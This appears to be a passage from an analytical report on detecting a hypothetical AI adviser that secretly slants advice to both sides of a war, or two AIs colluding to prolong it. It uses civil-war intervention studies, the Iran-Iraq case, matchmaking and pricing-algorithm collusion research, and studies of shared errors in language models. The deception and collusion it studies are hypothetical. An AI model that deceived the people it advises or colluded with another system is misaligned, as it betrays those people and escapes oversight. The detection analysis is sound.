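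An analyst with monthly records like Regan's can deal with this problem by counting a war as having outside help only from the month the help began. In the example, the chance of ending would then be 2% both before and after the outsiders arrived.

The harder problem is that some wars may be difficult to end from the start, for reasons that also attract outsiders. Potter and Scott give the intensity of an ethnic conflict as a possible example. Suppose that 80% of hard-to-end wars last four years, compared with 20% of other wars, and that outside help again has no effect. If two thirds of the wars that outsiders join are hard to end, compared with 28% of the wars they stay out of, then 60% of the wars with outsiders and 37% of the wars without them will last four years, which matches Regan's figures.

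Elbadawi and Sambanis (2000), in *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, tried to remove this bias by replacing actual intervention with expected intervention. They estimated how likely outsiders were to join each war, and found that high casualties made intervention more likely and ethnic divisions made it less likely. When they used that estimate to explain how long the wars lasted, they still found that intervention went with longer wars. Potter and Scott consider this an effective answer. But the method works only if the facts used to predict intervention have no other effect on the length of a war. Casualties probably affect it in other ways, since they exhaust armies and make governments more willing to negotiate, or more determined to get something for their losses.

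*Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars* (Regan and Aydin 2005) revised Regan's earlier model by letting the effect of each intervention fade over time and accounting for mediation attempts. Mediation mattered a great deal, and once the model included it, economic interventions could shorten wars. So the finding that outsiders prolong wars depends partly on what else the model includes.

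A comparison of wars fought with and without AI advisers would face the same difficulty. Governments in long, evenly matched wars have more time and more reason to adopt them, so wars with AI advisers could last longer than others even if all the advice was honest.

### Help for both sides at once

A civil war can end in a government victory, a rebel victory or a settlement, so looking only at its total length can obscure the effect of outside help. Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce (2008), in *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process*, analysed these endings separately for wars between 1816 and 1997. Help for one side brought that side's victory sooner. Interventions "on both the government and opposition sides" delayed a negotiated settlement.

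That phrase could mean that help for either side delays a settlement, or that help for both sides at once does. The first reading seems more natural, but Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, take the study to be about balanced interventions and describe stalemate as the most likely outcome of these. Under either reading, an analyst looking for a balancer should count each kind of ending separately, because a secret ally would make one side's victories more common, while a balancer should make victories by either side rarer.

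Han and Keskin analysed roughly 300 civil war episodes between 1975 and 2017. Both sides had foreign support in about a third of the years of fighting. They counted the pairs of states backing opposite sides, so a government with three foreign backers facing rebels with two gives six pairs. Each additional pair lowered the chance that the war would end in a given period by about 10%. For pairs of states that were already rivals, the reduction was about 29%, though the margin of error runs from roughly 6% to 46%. Support for only one side had no significant effect.

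They offer several reasons for this. Every extra backer has to accept a settlement, and each may doubt that the states on the other side will keep to it. Normally the two sides also learn from fighting which of them is stronger and adjust their demands, but a defeat is less informative if a foreign backer can replace the losses.

The results held up when Han and Keskin controlled for the total number of outsiders and when they excluded wars of ten years or more. But the effect cannot be the same for every pair of opposing backers. In 2014 Afghanistan's government had 50 foreign backers and the Taliban had four, which makes 200 pairs. If each pair lowered the chance of the war ending by 10%, the war would practically never end. Han and Keskin also tried to control for hidden differences between countries, but their method normally assumes that those differences are unrelated to the number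 of outsiders who join, which is the point in dispute.

The outsiders' aims may matter more than their number. Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, classified interventions in civil wars since the Second World War by their goals. States that intervened to pursue goals separate from those of the people fighting made wars substantially longer, an effect much larger than that of intervention in general. Cunningham argues that such a state becomes another party that must agree to any settlement, but it loses less from the fighting and expects to gain less from peace.

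A balancing AI would also have its own agenda and would not suffer from the fighting. But it would have no seat at the negotiations, so it could block a settlement only by persuading the negotiators.

### A stalemate that nobody in the middle arranges

Two openly hostile backers can produce a stalemate without any secret balancer. In *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (2016), Noel Anderson argued that "not losing" often matters more to outside backers than winning, because a decisive push could bring them into direct conflict with each other. Each backer therefore sends enough help to save its client from defeat but too little for a decisive victory. Anderson developed the argument in *Wars Without End* (2025).

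When the government falls behind, its backers send more help, and when the rebels fall behind, theirs do the same. This creates a restoring force, so from the results alone, the war could look exactly like one with a balancer. The help even moves to the other side when the lead changes, which would otherwise be the most specific sign of a balancer. But here the help comes from two sources, each loyal to one side, while a balancer is a single source that helps both sides or a pair secretly working together. An investigator therefore has to find out who supplied the help as well as who received it.

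The political scientist Bethany Lacina raised two objections in a review of *Wars Without End*. First, if a rival backer prevents a quick victory, wars with only one foreign backer should be the shortest. In Anderson's data, wars with no foreign backers ended soonest, although the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Second, Anderson checked whether outsiders tended to join wars that had already lasted a long time, but he did not discuss whether some hidden feature had made the wars both hard to end and attractive to outsiders from the start. Lacina doubts that statistics can fully rule this out.

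The end of the Cold War provides a rough test, because many outsiders then withdrew for reasons that had little to do with the wars. Rival states backed opposite sides in about 40% of civil wars during the Cold War and in about 20% afterwards. Anderson argues that this change helped make civil wars shorter. But Han and Keskin's estimates imply that, even after allowing for the number of opposing backers, a war was about 56% less likely to end in a given period during the Cold War than afterwards. Something else about those years, or the amount of aid, was also keeping wars going.

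### Why suspicious wars are long to begin with

People mostly ask whether someone manipulated a war when it has dragged on, so the wars they examine are selected for their length. Suppose there are 97 fair contests, the number of wars in Min's list of battles, and each ends when one side leads by ten. The average contest lasts 100 engagements, but the longest of the 97 will typically last about 420. A contest chosen in advance has only about a 1 in 140 chance of lasting that long.

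Looking only at wars in progress has a similar effect. If every war had a 2.1% chance of ending each month, the average war would last about four years. But the wars in progress on a randomly chosen day would average about eight years from start to finish, because a long war is in progress on more days than a short one.

Selection can also create the false appearance of a restoring force. A fair contest lasts for hundreds of engagements only if neither side pulls away, since otherwise it would have ended. In fair contests that last this long, a side that is five behind wins the next engagement about 58% of the time, even though each side had an even chance when they fought it. With a balancer of strength κ = 0.02, the figure is 60%. The typical lead is about 3.6 in these long fair contests and about 3.5 with the same balancer. An analyst who collected only long, undecided wars could therefore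 find capped leads and a trailing side that keeps recovering, even if nobody had interfered.

The simplest remedy is to analyze every contest of the same kind, including the short ones, and to start counting at the beginning of each. If that is impossible, the analyst can compare the suspicious contest with simulated fair contests that last as long. Another option is to test only what happens after the suspicion arose, but this takes time. If hazard rates are constant, Regan's figures imply that a war that came under suspicion after four years would have to continue for another four before its length gave a likelihood ratio of even 1.6.

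### Arms for Iran and intelligence for Iraq

Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, expecting a quick victory over a country in political disarray. Its army advanced far into Iran, but the Iranians drove it back within months, and by mid-1982 Iraq was on the defensive. The United States was officially neutral, but declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, show that President Ronald Reagan's administration had decided an Iranian victory would not serve American interests. It secretly gave Iraq intelligence and military support, and a presidential directive of April 1984 called for plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse".

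During the Iran-Iraq War, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon and gain influence in the Iranian government. Woodward (1986) reported in the Washington Post article *CIA Aiding Iraq in Gulf War* that the CIA had meanwhile been giving Iraq satellite data for bombing raids on Iranian oil terminals and power plants. One official called the combination "a cynical attempt to engineer a stalemate". Another said that any intelligence was for defensive purposes and meant to keep either side from winning or losing.

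The administration rejected the first description. *Source says U.S. sends data to Iraq* (Johnson, 1986), a Baltimore Sun report, quoted a senior official as saying that the aim had been for the war to end quickly with no winners or losers, and that nobody had wanted to prolong it. Trying to make sure that neither side wins is still a form of balancing. The officials disagreed mainly about whether the administration also wanted the war to go on.

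The timing of the arms sales suggests that they were not meant to balance the war. The third shipment came at about the time of a hostage's release, and the fourth left in late October 1986, shortly before another hostage went free on 2 November. A balancer would have armed Iran when it was behind, but a military analyst told Johnson that the war had been tilting slightly in Iran's favour. One official also said the United States had sold Iran too few weapons to change the outcome.

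The administration had also justified the sales as a way to protect Iran from Soviet intervention. But Woodward and Morgan (1987) reported in *Soviet Threat Toward Iran Overstated, Casey Concluded* that CIA director William Casey had concluded in the spring of 1986 that this threat was smaller than the agency had believed. The sales continued after that, which fits the hostage explanation better.

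The help for Iraq looks more like balancing. Warren L. Nelson, writing in the Iran Times, argues that Reagan never set out to ensure an Iraqi victory, but supplied intelligence when Iraq seemed about to lose. One official told Woodward that the United States had pressed Iraq not to destroy Iran's main oil terminal, which suggests that Washington wanted to limit Iraq's gains. But other sources said that Casey had encouraged Iraq to attack more economic targets. The evidence therefore fits a policy of preventing Iraq's defeat and a separate hostage deal better than a single plan to keep the two sides level. Some officials may still have welcomed the stalemate that the two policies together seemed likely to produce.

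### The charge of false intelligence

In January 1987 the New York Times reported that the United States had given Iran and Iraq deliberately distorted intelligence so that neither would win. If true, this would be very close to what a balancing AI adviser might do. Woodward and Morgan reported the next day that a CIA spokesman had called the article false and said that misleading either side would be "stupid". Secretary of State George Shultz said that as far as he knew, the information given to Iraq had been accurate.

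The CIA's denial is weak evidence, because the agency would probably have issued one whether or not the story was true. Shultz's answer covered only Iraq and only what he knew. The most specific testimony came from a congressional source, who told Woodward and Morgan that the intelligence given to Iran was generally accurate, with one exception, when the Americans overstated the strength of Iraqi forces so that Iran would not attack. The source was anonymous, but admitted a particular deception and gave its purpose. This doesn't establish a regular practice of deceiving both sides.

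Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that a senior Iraqi official had accused the United States of intentionally misleading Iraq about Iran's military intentions. Iraq's deputy prime minister said it was clear that Washington had wanted Iraq to be defeated. He had just learned that the Americans were arming Iran, so he had reason to reinterpret earlier mistakes as sabotage. He could not have told from Iraq's files alone whether the United States was balancing the two sides or wanted Iran to win.

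Anyone with both sides' records could easily have identified the false report to Iran. Iraq knew how strong its forces were and Iran had the American estimate, but neither country could compare the two alone. Even with both sets of records, checking a sample of the briefings might not have been enough. If only one briefing was false, an audit of a random tenth would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

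### How the dealings came to light

A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran on 3 November 1986. Woodward's article about the intelligence for Iraq followed six weeks later, based on unnamed officials and other sources. An analyst told Johnson that rumours about the satellite data had circulated in military and intelligence circles for nearly two years. The Senate's intelligence committee was investigating the arms sales by the end of the year.

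Some of the story took much longer to emerge. Early reports said the United States began regularly sharing intelligence with Iraq in the mid-1980s. The New York Times' *U.S. Secretly Aided Iraq Against Iran Early In War* (1992) reported that the sharing had begun more than two years before its supposed start in December 1984, and that CIA witnesses had not disclosed this at Senate hearings in 1991. The National Security Archive credits reporters, congressman Henry Gonzalez's staff and Freedom of Information Act requests for most of what the public now knows. None of these accounts describes anyone discovering the policy by analysing the course of the war.

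Iraq's air raids in 1986 gave Iran reason to suspect that someone was helping Iraq choose its targets. In August, just after the CIA set up a direct link to Baghdad, Iraqi aircraft surprised Iran by bombing an oil terminal on Sirri Island that the Iranians had apparently thought was safe. In November they reached tankers at Larak Island, probably the longest raid of the war, and in December they hit a power plant near the Soviet border. But better aircraft or more experienced pilots could also have explained the improvement, and even if Iran had confirmed its suspicion, it would have learned of help for only one side.

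The arms for Iran would have been harder to spot from the fighting, because an Iranian unit that suddenly had more missiles could have got them from many places. The United States had equipped Iran's armed forces before the revolution, and Iran was already looking for more American weapons in Israel, Europe, Asia and South America. Dozens of governments and companies sold weapons to the two countries.

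The stalemate was not surprising either. American estimates gave Iraq at least a four-to-one advantage in the main types of military equipment, while Iran had about three times as many people and sent waves of young irregular soldiers into battle. An observer could have argued that either country was stronger, and could not have shown that the war was too even without knowing which side should have been winning. The front also shifted decisively only a few times, which left few opportunities to see whether American help changed when the lead did. The battlefield record alone would almost certainly not have revealed that one government was helping both sides.

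This case shows that a government needs many people to balance a war secretly. Officials approved the arms sales, intermediaries arranged them, and analysts prepared the satellite data. Many people could therefore talk to reporters or testify to Congress. An AI adviser could slant its advice to two armies without any human accomplices. Investigators would then have no insider to question and would have to rely on transcripts, if anyone had kept them. The case cannot be used to estimate how often secret balancing is discovered, because schemes that never leaked are missing from the historical record.

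## Matchmaking and pricing software that serves rivals at once

Commercial software already serves rivals on a large scale, without the officials and intermediaries that the Reagan administration needed. Online games use software to match players against each other, and their owners earn more when players keep playing. Pricing programs recommend prices to competing petrol stations and competing landlords. In both cases, people have tried to work out from the results whether the software was quietly changing the contest.

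### Why honest matchmaking produces even records

Most online games pair players of similar skill. The software raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, so someone who wins often meets stronger opponents until she wins about half of her matches.

This is a restoring force, and the Elo rating system, best known from chess, shows how strong it can be. In Elo, a player rated d points above her opponent has a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning. With a common setting, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points and losing to one takes away 16. Suppose a player starts with an accurate rating and always meets opponents who have the same rating as she does and deserve it. Once she has won L more matches than she has lost, her rating is 16L points too high, and her chance of winning the next match is about

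1/2 − 0.023 × L.

That is the formula for the balancer in the theory section, with κ = 0.023 instead of 0.02. After 1,000 matches, her win rate would typically be about 0.2 percentage points from 50%, compared with 1.6 points for a fair coin. An honest matchmaker should therefore produce a record that looks too even to be chance.

The same mechanism hides interference. Suppose the software secretly weakened her play, giving her only a 40% chance of beating a player of equal skill. Her rating would fall by about 70 points, and she would again win half her matches, now against weaker opponents. In total, she would lose four or five more matches than she won, however long she kept playing. Her win rate would also not reveal software that helped whichever player was behind in a match, because she would get that help about as often as her opponents.

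Losing streaks are also poor evidence of secret balancing. *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), a paper by Activision, which publishes the shooting game *Call of Duty*, reports that about 3% of players would lose five perfectly even matches in a row. Over 100 such matches, about 81% of players would have a losing streak of at least five.

An analyst looking for interference within matches needs the running score and has to allow for coasting, as in the basketball studies. In a football video game that publishes each footballer's speed, a better test might be to compare how fast the same footballer sprints when his team is ahead and when it is behind. The mood of the person playing would affect when the footballer sprints, but it shouldn't affect his top speed.

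### Opponents chosen to keep people playing

A matchmaker can also help a player who has been losing by choosing their opponent, without changing the match itself. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed a system that chooses opponents to minimise the number of people who stop playing. Most of the team worked at the games company Electronic Arts.

They first measured how recent results affected quitting in one of EA's games. Of the players who had just lost three matches in a row, 5.1% did not play again that week. The figure was about 2.7% after two losses and a win, 3.7% after three wins, and 4.9% after two wins and a loss. If a player with two straight losses meets one with two straight wins, their risks of quitting add up to about 7.6% if the first player wins and 8.8% if the second wins. The system would therefore reduce quitting by matching the player on the losing streak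 with a weaker opponent who has been winning.

The software estimates the combined risk that the two players in each possible pair will stop playing, then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated players modelled on 36.9 million real matches. In pools of 200 to 500 players, it kept about 0.7% more of them playing over the next eight hours than matching by skill did, but in pools of 100 it kept about 1% fewer. They calculate that a gain of 0.7% per match would grow to 15% over 20 matches, but the simulation didn't test this because each round started with a fresh pool.

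Matching by skill did no better than random pairing in most of the simulations. Chen and colleagues also show that if only the latest result affects quitting, even matches are the best choice when a win and a loss together drive away more people than two draws, and the worst when they drive away fewer. A business that wants to keep its customers might therefore balance their contests or do the opposite, depending on what makes them leave. Chen and colleagues add that the same system could maximise spending instead.

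An outsider with enough match histories could probably detect such a system. Under skill matching, a losing streak lowers a player's rating and so brings weaker opponents, but their skill should still be close to the player's new rating. If they were consistently weaker than that, the software would be taking something besides skill into account.

### The dispute over EA's football games

EA holds a patent on dynamic difficulty adjustment, a technique that makes a game harder or easier depending on how the player is doing. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the plaintiffs in a class action filed in November 2020 alleged that EA secretly used it in its football game *FIFA*. They claimed that the software made footballers perform below their listed abilities so that people would buy packs of random players, hoping to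 find better ones.

EA denied this and let the plaintiffs see technical information and talk to its engineers. The plaintiffs withdrew the case the following February, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* repeats that the company doesn't adjust difficulty in the Ultimate Team matches of its football, American football and ice hockey games.

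The withdrawal is good evidence for EA, because the plaintiffs stood to gain from continuing and had seen more than any player could. But it isn't a court ruling, and other players have to take the engineers' explanation on trust. EA's denial also covers only the difficulty of matches, not how EA chooses opponents. Access to the people who built the software ended the dispute, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that an AI's developer is best placed to detect secret balancing.

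### Activision's experiment

Activision states openly in its paper that it balances teams to make the result as unpredictable as possible. In most modes, the software gathers a group of players, tries every possible division into two teams, and keeps the one with the smallest difference in skill.

In early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching in Call of Duty, without removing it, for half of the players in North America. PC Gamer's headline was *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*. After a month, Activision divided the players into ten groups by skill and compared each group with similar players under the normal rules. Fewer players returned within two weeks in every group except the most skilled tenth, where more did. Quitting mid-match rose for 80% of players, and lopsided results became more common for everyone. When Activision tightened skill matching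 instead, 90% of players quit less, but the best players had a worse experience, so the company did not adopt the change.

These results show that a company can have a strong commercial reason to keep contests close. The experiment was also a version of the random withholding described earlier, since players were randomly assigned to the weaker balancing. Activision could measure the effect because it controlled the software and had a very large number of players, but no single player could have measured it from her own matches.

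Activision admits that friends from the two halves sometimes played together, which makes the comparison less clear. The problem would be worse with two armies in the same war, because advice given to one immediately changes the other's situation.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

Pricing software advises competitors who would normally try to undercut each other. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €500 a day at a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns €1,800 a day until its rival matches the cut. If the rival takes a week to react, the station gains an extra €5,600, and the low prices would have to last more than 11 days to cancel that gain. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the gain is only about €33, which two hours of low prices would cancel. A program that learns from experience may learn that cutting prices is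 unprofitable. If both stations' programs learn this, prices stay high without any agreement.

Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe another way prices can become coordinated. If competitors all use the same program and it draws on data from each of them, it can coordinate their prices like the hub of a wheel. This resembles a single AI serving both sides of a war, while two separate programs that learn not to compete resemble a pair of colluding AIs.

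Pricing software that weakens competition differs from a secret balancer in whom it harms. The software's users profit while their customers pay more, so the users have no reason to complain. A secret balancer harms the rivals it advises, and they would want to find it.

### German petrol stations before and after

The best evidence on real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but nobody published which stations had bought it.

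The economists inferred the dates from the stations' behaviour, Clark and Ershov explain. They used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20% of stations qualified. Some would have qualified by chance, since every measure has a sharpest week even if nothing important happened. But chance would not explain why most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just as the software was coming onto the market.

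Stations might have bought the software because of something else that was affecting their profits, such as a new manager. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all of its stations, for reasons unrelated to any one of them. With this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins (the difference between the retail and wholesale price) by about 15%.

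Stations with no competitor nearby served as a control, much as bad passes and steals did in the basketball study. If better demand forecasts had raised margins without weakening competition, these stations should have benefited too, but their margins did not rise significantly.

The most useful comparison, from an earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), was between two-station markets at different stages of adoption. Where only one station had adopted pricing software, margins didn't change. Where both had, margins were about 38% higher than where neither had, and the rise began about a year after the second adoption. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. One would expect both the delay and the quick retaliation if the programs were learning that undercutting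 is unprofitable.

In both the draft and the published version, margins rose only if every competitor had adopted, but the exact figures are less certain than this pattern. The draft used three measures of behaviour, classified 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. For markets with two or three stations that had all adopted, Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40%, but the website of the marketing research organisation MSI (2024) gives 30% in its description of a talk by Ershov.

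The dating method could mistake another change for adoption of the software, a problem that would also matter for AI advisers. A station that started matching its competitors faster because of a new company policy, for example, could count as an adopter, and faster matching might raise margins even without the software. Predicting adoption from the brand's behaviour helps only if the brand did not change its pricing policy at the same time. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

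### Screening for prices that barely move

Economists can also search for cartels without knowing who has agreed to what. Members of a cartel have little reason to change the agreed price when their costs change slightly, so their prices may vary less than competitive ones. A variance screen flags markets where prices are unusually steady. It is similar to the test for a capped lead, which also checks for less variation than expected.

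If collusion halved the standard deviation of prices, a screen with ten independent prices from each market and a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 85% of the cartels. But if one market in 100 had a cartel, only about 15% of the flagged markets would have one.

Competitive markets can also have steady prices, for example when costs are stable or customers have long contracts. If the standard deviation were 30% lower than normal in a fifth of the competitive markets, the screen would flag about 34% of that fifth, and only about 7% of all flagged markets would have a cartel. The screen could also miss programs like those at the petrol stations, which may keep prices high while changing them several times a day to follow the oil price.

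Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities have mostly looked for explicit communication between companies, partly because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price. They suggest testing pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flagging any program that punishes price cuts to keep prices high. A government could similarly test an AI adviser in simulated wars.

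### Language models as price-setters

In a simulated market, the researcher decides which seller uses which program and so doesn't have to guess adoption dates. Learning programs simpler than language models have kept prices high in such experiments without communicating. However, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models are more plausible as real price-setters because they can take instructions in ordinary language and work in many settings without that training. Researchers have therefore started to test whether language models also arrive at high prices without instructions to collude.

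*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises a common objection to such experiments, that most use identical or nearly identical programs while real companies use different models, instructions and data. It sets up a market in which the agents can differ and each sees only its own price, sales and profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets that mix different language models. These experiments matter for secret balancing because two rival armies might well buy their AI advisers from different countries. If collusion broke down whenever the models differed, the main danger would come from rivals who use the same model.

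High prices in these experiments can arise without cooperation between the models. Assad and colleagues' draft mentions research in which similar pricing programs made matching mistakes that kept prices above the competitive level. Replacing one seller's model with an unrelated one would disrupt both cooperation and matching mistakes, so a more informative test would be to force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates and later returns to the high price. A mistake about demand alone would not explain that response.

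### RealPage

The largest legal dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general claimed that landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas.

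The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and the company may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

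Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. The settling companies deny the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the settlements. A court in Washington, DC, has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for that city's lawsuit (Monterose 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

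The payments to renters will depend partly on estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% across markets. An outsider would find it hard to tell a 2% overcharge from the effect of a new employer in town. The government's complaint relied heavily on what went into the software and how it worked, which no one could have learned from the rents.

The federal settlement also suggests a safeguard against a balancer that serves both sides, which is to keep each rival's confidential data from the other's adviser. The balancer would then have only public news from which to judge which side was behind.

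### Comparing contests by the date of adoption

An investigator could apply the petrol study's design to conflicts between users of AI advisers by collecting many similar contests, finding out when each rival began to use AI, and comparing the results when neither, one or both were using it. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of adviser if the rivals are otherwise equal.

| Adviser | One rival uses it | Both rivals use it |
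|---|---|---|
| Honest and useful | The user wins more often | Results are about as even as before |
| One balancer that serves any client | The user recovers when behind but wastes its leads | Leads shrink and contests last longer |
| Two systems that collude | The user wins more often | Leads shrink and contests last longer |

If two AI systems were colluding, the most telling result would be a change that appears only after the second rival adopts one. The investigator would still need a control, because honest advisers might make both sides better at defence, which would also prolong the fighting. Work without an opponent, such as moving supplies in peacetime, could serve as that control, just as a petrol station without competitors does for pricing software. If the AI improved that work but attacks began to fail once both armies had it, the difference would have to come from something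 about the contest itself. That could still be better defence, so the investigator would also have to judge the quality of the advice.

The main difficulty, as with foreign backers in civil wars, is that rivals may adopt AI because a contest has become close. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that the trailing side wins 55% of engagements in the closer half of contests and 45% in the other half. If rivals adopt AI in 80% of the closer contests and 20% of the others, the trailing side will win 53% of engagements in contests with AI and 47% in those without. AI would appear to raise the trailing side's win rate by six percentage points.

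Comparing each contest with its own past removes this error if the contest was always close. It doesn't help if the rivals adopted AI in response to a recent change. For example, if two rivals are equal and one turns to AI after winning no more than two of its last ten engagements, it will have won about 18% of those ten on average. It will then win about 50% of the next ten even if the AI does nothing, so an investigator would see a losing side recover as soon as it had an AI adviser.

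To avoid this problem, the investigator can look for adoptions that had nothing to do with how the contest was going. An alliance that supplies the same AI to all its members on a fixed timetable, or a national party that buys it for every local campaign, would be the closest parallel to a petrol brand's headquarters. A supplier's unexpected withdrawal from a country would also provide a test, because any balancing should stop when the AI is no longer used. The investigator should also check that, before adoption, the contests that later used AI were developing in the same way as those that did not.

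This comparison needs more data than counting the trailing side's wins. To detect a five-point rise in the trailing side's chance of winning, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, an investigator would need about 2,500 independent engagements in each of four groups (before and after, with and without AI). Detecting a two-point rise would take about 15,500 per group. The economists had three years of prices from every petrol station in Germany. Local election campaigns might eventually provide enough contests, but wars probably won't.

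Armies may also keep their adoption dates secret. An investigator could try to infer them from sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster orders or more targets per day, but a new commander or weapon might cause the same changes. Wrong dates would put some contests in the wrong group, which would usually make a real effect look smaller. If the effect took a year to appear, as it did at the petrol stations, many wars would end or change too much before anyone could measure it.

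## Experiments on language models that make the same mistakes

An investigator who has both rivals' records can compare the advisers' mistakes, which needs records from only one war instead of hundreds. Shared mistakes may suggest that someone misled both sides, just as matching wrong answers on an exam may suggest copying. Examiners have worked out how much such matches prove, but this is harder to do for language models, which often choose the same wrong answer without any contact.

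### How examiners detect copying

Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared right ones, because students who know the subject will agree on the right answer anyway. Suppose two students each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 81% of questions if they worked separately and on 90% if one copied everything from the other, so a shared right answer is only 1.1 times as likely with copying. If their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer to 0.33% of questions when working separately and to 10% with copying. A shared wrong answer is therefore 30 times as likely with copying, which makes it as strong evidence as about 32 shared right answers.

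The likelihood ratio is much lower for a tempting mistake. If four in five students choose the same wrong option, two who work separately will both choose it 64% of the time, compared with 80% if one copies the other, so the ratio is only 1.25.

Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, describes the K-index, which the US-based Educational Testing Service used to judge whether two people's wrong answers matched unusually often. He found that the index is usually cautious because it overstates how likely the agreement was to arise by chance.

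Another index, Wollack's omega, takes the suspected copier's ability into account. As Sunbul and Yormaz explain, a statistical model estimates how likely a person of that ability is to choose each option. The expected number of matches is the sum of the probabilities of the options that the other person chose. Omega is the observed number of matches minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. It counts matches on right answers as well as wrong ones. The software guide *Wollack Omega* gives a default threshold of 3.09, which honest examinees should exceed about once in 1,000 comparisons.

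Two people's answers can look strikingly similar but be unremarkable given their ability. *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) gives the example of two strong candidates who were both right on 40 of 56 questions and both wrong on three. For candidates of their ability, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 56% of the time.

Zopluoglu estimated the difficulty of those questions from 6,000 people's answers. There are far fewer AI models, and they have learned from much of the same text, so a mistake in that text could turn up in many models' answers.

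### How often language models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. For each pair, it measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on another set, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

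More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them. Better models may rule out the implausible options and be left with the same tempting wrong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right. They also had 20 models score how well job applicants' CVs fitted various vacancies. The models' errors relative to human scores had a correlation of about 0.65, so models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions.

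Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, compares two models' agreement with what one would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is 0.28. A negative score would mean they agree less often than chance predicts. The full measure also uses each model's confidence in each option. Among 130 models, the score rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. However,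 CAPA assumes that chance errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, as the 33% figure does.

Newer models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Faulty questions caused some of the shared mistakes. A few referred to a document that the models did not have, and one contained a misprint.

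Rivals who buy from different countries may not avoid the problem. The four strongest models in the Colombian test, which included the Chinese model GLM 5.2, gave very similar answers, though partly because they were usually right. The evidence is mixed on whether related models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design did. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 small models for numerical estimates, found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others. The errors had so much in common that 30 estimates from different models would carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

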